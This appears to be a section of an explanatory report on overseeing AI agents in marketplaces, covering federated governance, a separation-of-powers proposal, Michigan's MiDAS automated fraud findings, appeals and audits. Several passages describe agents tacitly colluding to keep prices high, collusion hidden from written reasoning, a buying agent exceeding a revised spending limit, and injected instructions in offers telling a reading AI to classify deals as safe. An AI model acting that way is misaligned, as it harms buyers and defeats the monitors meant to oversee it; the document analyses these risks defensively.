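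### A shared agreement for agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A marketplace usually belongs to the second group, which they call federated governance. It has two layers.

| Layer | What it contains |
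|---|---|
| Agreement | Standards of conduct, shared definitions of terms such as "authorise payment", ways to settle disputes, joint tests, and duties to report incidents and share monitoring data |
| Infrastructure | Verified identities, a tamper-evident log, monitoring of all the agents together, and automatic limits or pauses |

The agreement sets out what each firm must do about its own agents, and the infrastructure covers patterns that no single firm can see. Each firm digitally signs a record of its agents' actions. The signature proves that the firm stood by the record, but not that the record is true.

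In one of the framework's examples, several retailers' agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement. If a firm's monitoring finds signs of this in an agent's written reasoning, the owner must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. If it finds nothing, the marketplace's software detects the matching price rises and suspends the agents automatically.

It makes sense to have two chances to catch collusion, since agents' written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal it. The automatic suspension is harder to defend. Prices can rise together because a shared cost rose, and the retailers in the example would then lose their sales before anyone had checked whether they colluded. Suspending all of them could also leave buyers with nobody to buy from.

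The framework barely covers the marketplace operator's own motives. It excludes market failures by design and treats a platform that introduces its own agents as one more participant. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves the monitoring to an operator that may profit from high prices.

### Separating rules, execution and judgment

A more radical proposal is to divide work among agents as a constitution divides the work of government. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result, and proposes assigning these powers to three separate branches.

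1. Legislation defines the task and its limits in smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain.
2. Execution performs the task inside protected computing hardware that can prove which program it ran.
3. Adjudication checks the output before the system releases a result or takes an irreversible step. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that makes decisions under rules written into blockchain software.

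In market oversight, this would stop the software that flags a trader from also setting the penalty. Tomašev and colleagues' recommendations do not include that protection.

Formal separation, however, may not produce independent judgment. If all three branches run on the same language model, they may make the same mistake. Decentralised organisations also often give votes to token holders, so a firm with many tokens could influence a ruling about its own agents. Ruan acknowledges that the conditions under which everyone would accept such rulings need more work. The paper comes from the NetX Foundation, and its proposal is built around NetX's own platform and token. Its main case study, on cross-border payments, is only a design, so there is no evidence yet that the separation reduces errors.

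### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency has already used a single system to detect suspected fraud, decide whether it had occurred and set penalties. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency began using the $52 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The process could run from start to finish without a person, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

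1. The software searched claimants' records for discrepancies and raised a flag.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules, to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud.
4. It started collecting the money, for example by intercepting tax refunds or taking part of a person's wages.

Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

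In December 2014, for example, the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and billed him $19,910. He appealed on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it read the information he had submitted, decided he had been entitled to his benefits all along, and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) gives these dates.

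Some accounts, including Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), say that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That seems to be the total number of people accused, rightly or wrongly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports about 40,000 people in roughly 50,000 cases, some of which the agency confirmed on review.

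| | Fully automated cases | Cases with some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 22,000 | About 28,000 |
| Share of reviewed findings that were wrong | 93% | 47.5% |
| Progress of the review by May 2017 | Complete | 14,454 cases reviewed |

If the second rate held for the cases still under review, about 34,000 of the 50,000 findings were wrong, which is still a very poor result. The 93% figure, which the agency's director, Dale (2023), also uses, means the automated findings had a precision of 7%. It isn't the false-positive rate, because it leaves out the honest claimants MiDAS never accused.

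Much of the trouble came from the agency averaging workers' wages over a whole quarter. Among the reversals in cases with some staff involvement, 72% involved wages averaged this way. Suppose a worker earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks. Averaging spreads the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have earned $462 a week while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

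The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in August 2015. By then people had lost wages and tax refunds, and Carr describes claimants who went bankrupt or lost their homes. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages if the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

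The settlement covered only about 3,000 people and averaged around $6,700 each before legal fees. It covered so few partly because the case could include only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Many of the others who had lost money to a false accusation therefore got nothing from it.

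### Notice, human decisions, appeals and error rates

Proper notice means telling people what they are suspected of and giving them time to answer. A state audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Another claimant in the court case, Teddy Broe, said he never received the agency's early letters. An overseer of AI agents should notify the owner as well as the agent, list the transactions in question and name the rule that triggered the alert, and it should never treat a failure to reply as proof of guilt.

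Requiring a human decision offers less protection than it seems to. Staff had played some part in the 28,000 Michigan cases, yet nearly half of those reviewed by May 2017 were wrong. Someone who merely approves the output of a faulty calculation adds little scrutiny. Reviewers need the underlying records, enough time to read them and the authority to reject the output.

Bauserman's right of appeal didn't protect his refund. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had started to grow before MiDAS launched. It would have helped to bar collection while an appeal is pending and to release a hold automatically if nobody reviews it by a deadline. A deadline would also make the operator bear the consequences of its own delays.

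The system ran for nearly two years, but published error rates could have exposed the problem in the first few weeks. If 93% of early findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 mistakes. The operator of a market overseer could check a random sample of its holds every week and publish the share imposed by mistake.

These protections also depend on who runs the overseer. Michigan's claimants could sue because the state constitution binds the state. If a private marketplace freezes a seller's account, the seller would usually have to rely on a contract that the marketplace wrote. Governments that leave holds to private operators may need to require notice and appeal by law.

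### Who checks the overseer

Every operator in the table can fall under the influence of those it watches. According to Hadfield and Clark, an industry can gain influence over a public regulator through campaign money, shared professional networks and the regulator's dependence on it for information. An overseer of AI agents could easily also come to depend on the companies that supply the agents' models.

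Two reviewers that each miss 20% of frauds will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they run on the same model and fail on the same cases. An overseer that shares a model with the agents could similarly fail to detect their tricks, and its supplier would have a commercial interest in how it judged them. Using a different supplier reduces the risk, though models from different companies can still share training data and weaknesses.

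Agents can also attack an overseer through the messages it reads. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. A dishonest seller's agent could similarly hide an instruction in an offer, telling any AI that reads it to classify the deal as safe. It is therefore safer to have ordinary programs calculate the alerts from prices and payments, and to use language models only to help a person understand the alerts.

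If a market's only overseer fails and there is no fallback plan, trading must either stop or continue unmonitored. An operator could plan to let small orders continue while large ones wait. If someone else held a second copy of the logs, investigators could later check what happened during the failure, and the operator would find it harder to delete evidence of its own mistakes.

Independent audits are the usual remedy for an overseer that nobody watches. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that a state law signed in July is the first in the US to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models, the most advanced ones, starting in 2028. The law doesn't cover market overseers, but a similar law could.

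An annual audit would be too slow on its own, because the operator could change its software many times between visits. An auditor could use the yearly visit to check who can change the alert thresholds, whether the logs are intact and whether staff handle appeals on time. Planted frauds and random samples of holds could measure the overseer's accuracy all year. The auditor should choose these cases, because an operator that knew them in advance could prepare for them.

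### Dividing the work in a market of purchasing agents

Suppose 300 companies use AI agents to buy laptops, paper and other office supplies from 40 suppliers, whose agents negotiate on a single marketplace. One workable arrangement would divide the duties among several of the operators.

| Duty | Who does it | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Set spending limits | The company that owns the agent | The agent rechecks the limit before every purchase |
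| Keep identities and logs | The marketplace | Companies sign their own records, and the regulator gets a daily copy |
| Hold suspected fraud | The marketplace | One order at a time, for at most 24 hours |
| Decide whether a hold continues | A licensed private reviewer | The regulator assigns the reviewer, and the marketplace pays a fixed fee |
| Screen for collusion | The public regulator | An alert can start an investigation but not a suspension |
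| Impose fines and bans | The public regulator | The company can appeal to a court |
| Test the overseers | A separate auditor | The auditor publishes the error rates |

The first duty prevents a mistake that Reid and colleagues describe. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent last checked its authority when the negotiation began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. A short cooling-off period would also give the company time to cancel.

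Now suppose the marketplace handles 50,000 orders a day, of which 50 are fraudulent. Its software holds 40 of these, along with about 100 honest orders (0.2%). At ten minutes each, the 140 holds take 23 hours to review, so three people could decide them all in a day. About 71% of the holds would fall on honest companies. A day's delay does little harm to an order for printer paper, but it would ruin a booking for a hotel room that night, so a travel marketplace would need faster reviewers or fewer holds.

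Collusion needs a different response. Suppose eight suppliers raise the price of the same laptop from €920 to €1,000 within a day. The marketplace lets the sales continue, and the regulator compares its logs with those from other sites. If the manufacturer has just raised its wholesale price by €75, there is probably nothing to investigate. If neither the suppliers' costs nor prices on other sites have changed, the regulator can demand the suppliers' instructions and internal logs.

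Leaving the suppliers in the market during an investigation costs buyers money. If they purchase 500 laptops a week and overpay by €80 on each, they lose about €1 million over six months. The regulator could recover some of this through fines or damages if it proves an agreement.

If the agents reached the high price without agreeing to it, the regulator might have no power to punish anybody. The marketplace could still change its rules, for example by hiding suppliers' prices from each other. But it may not want to, because it earns a commission on every laptop, so the regulator would need the power to order the change.
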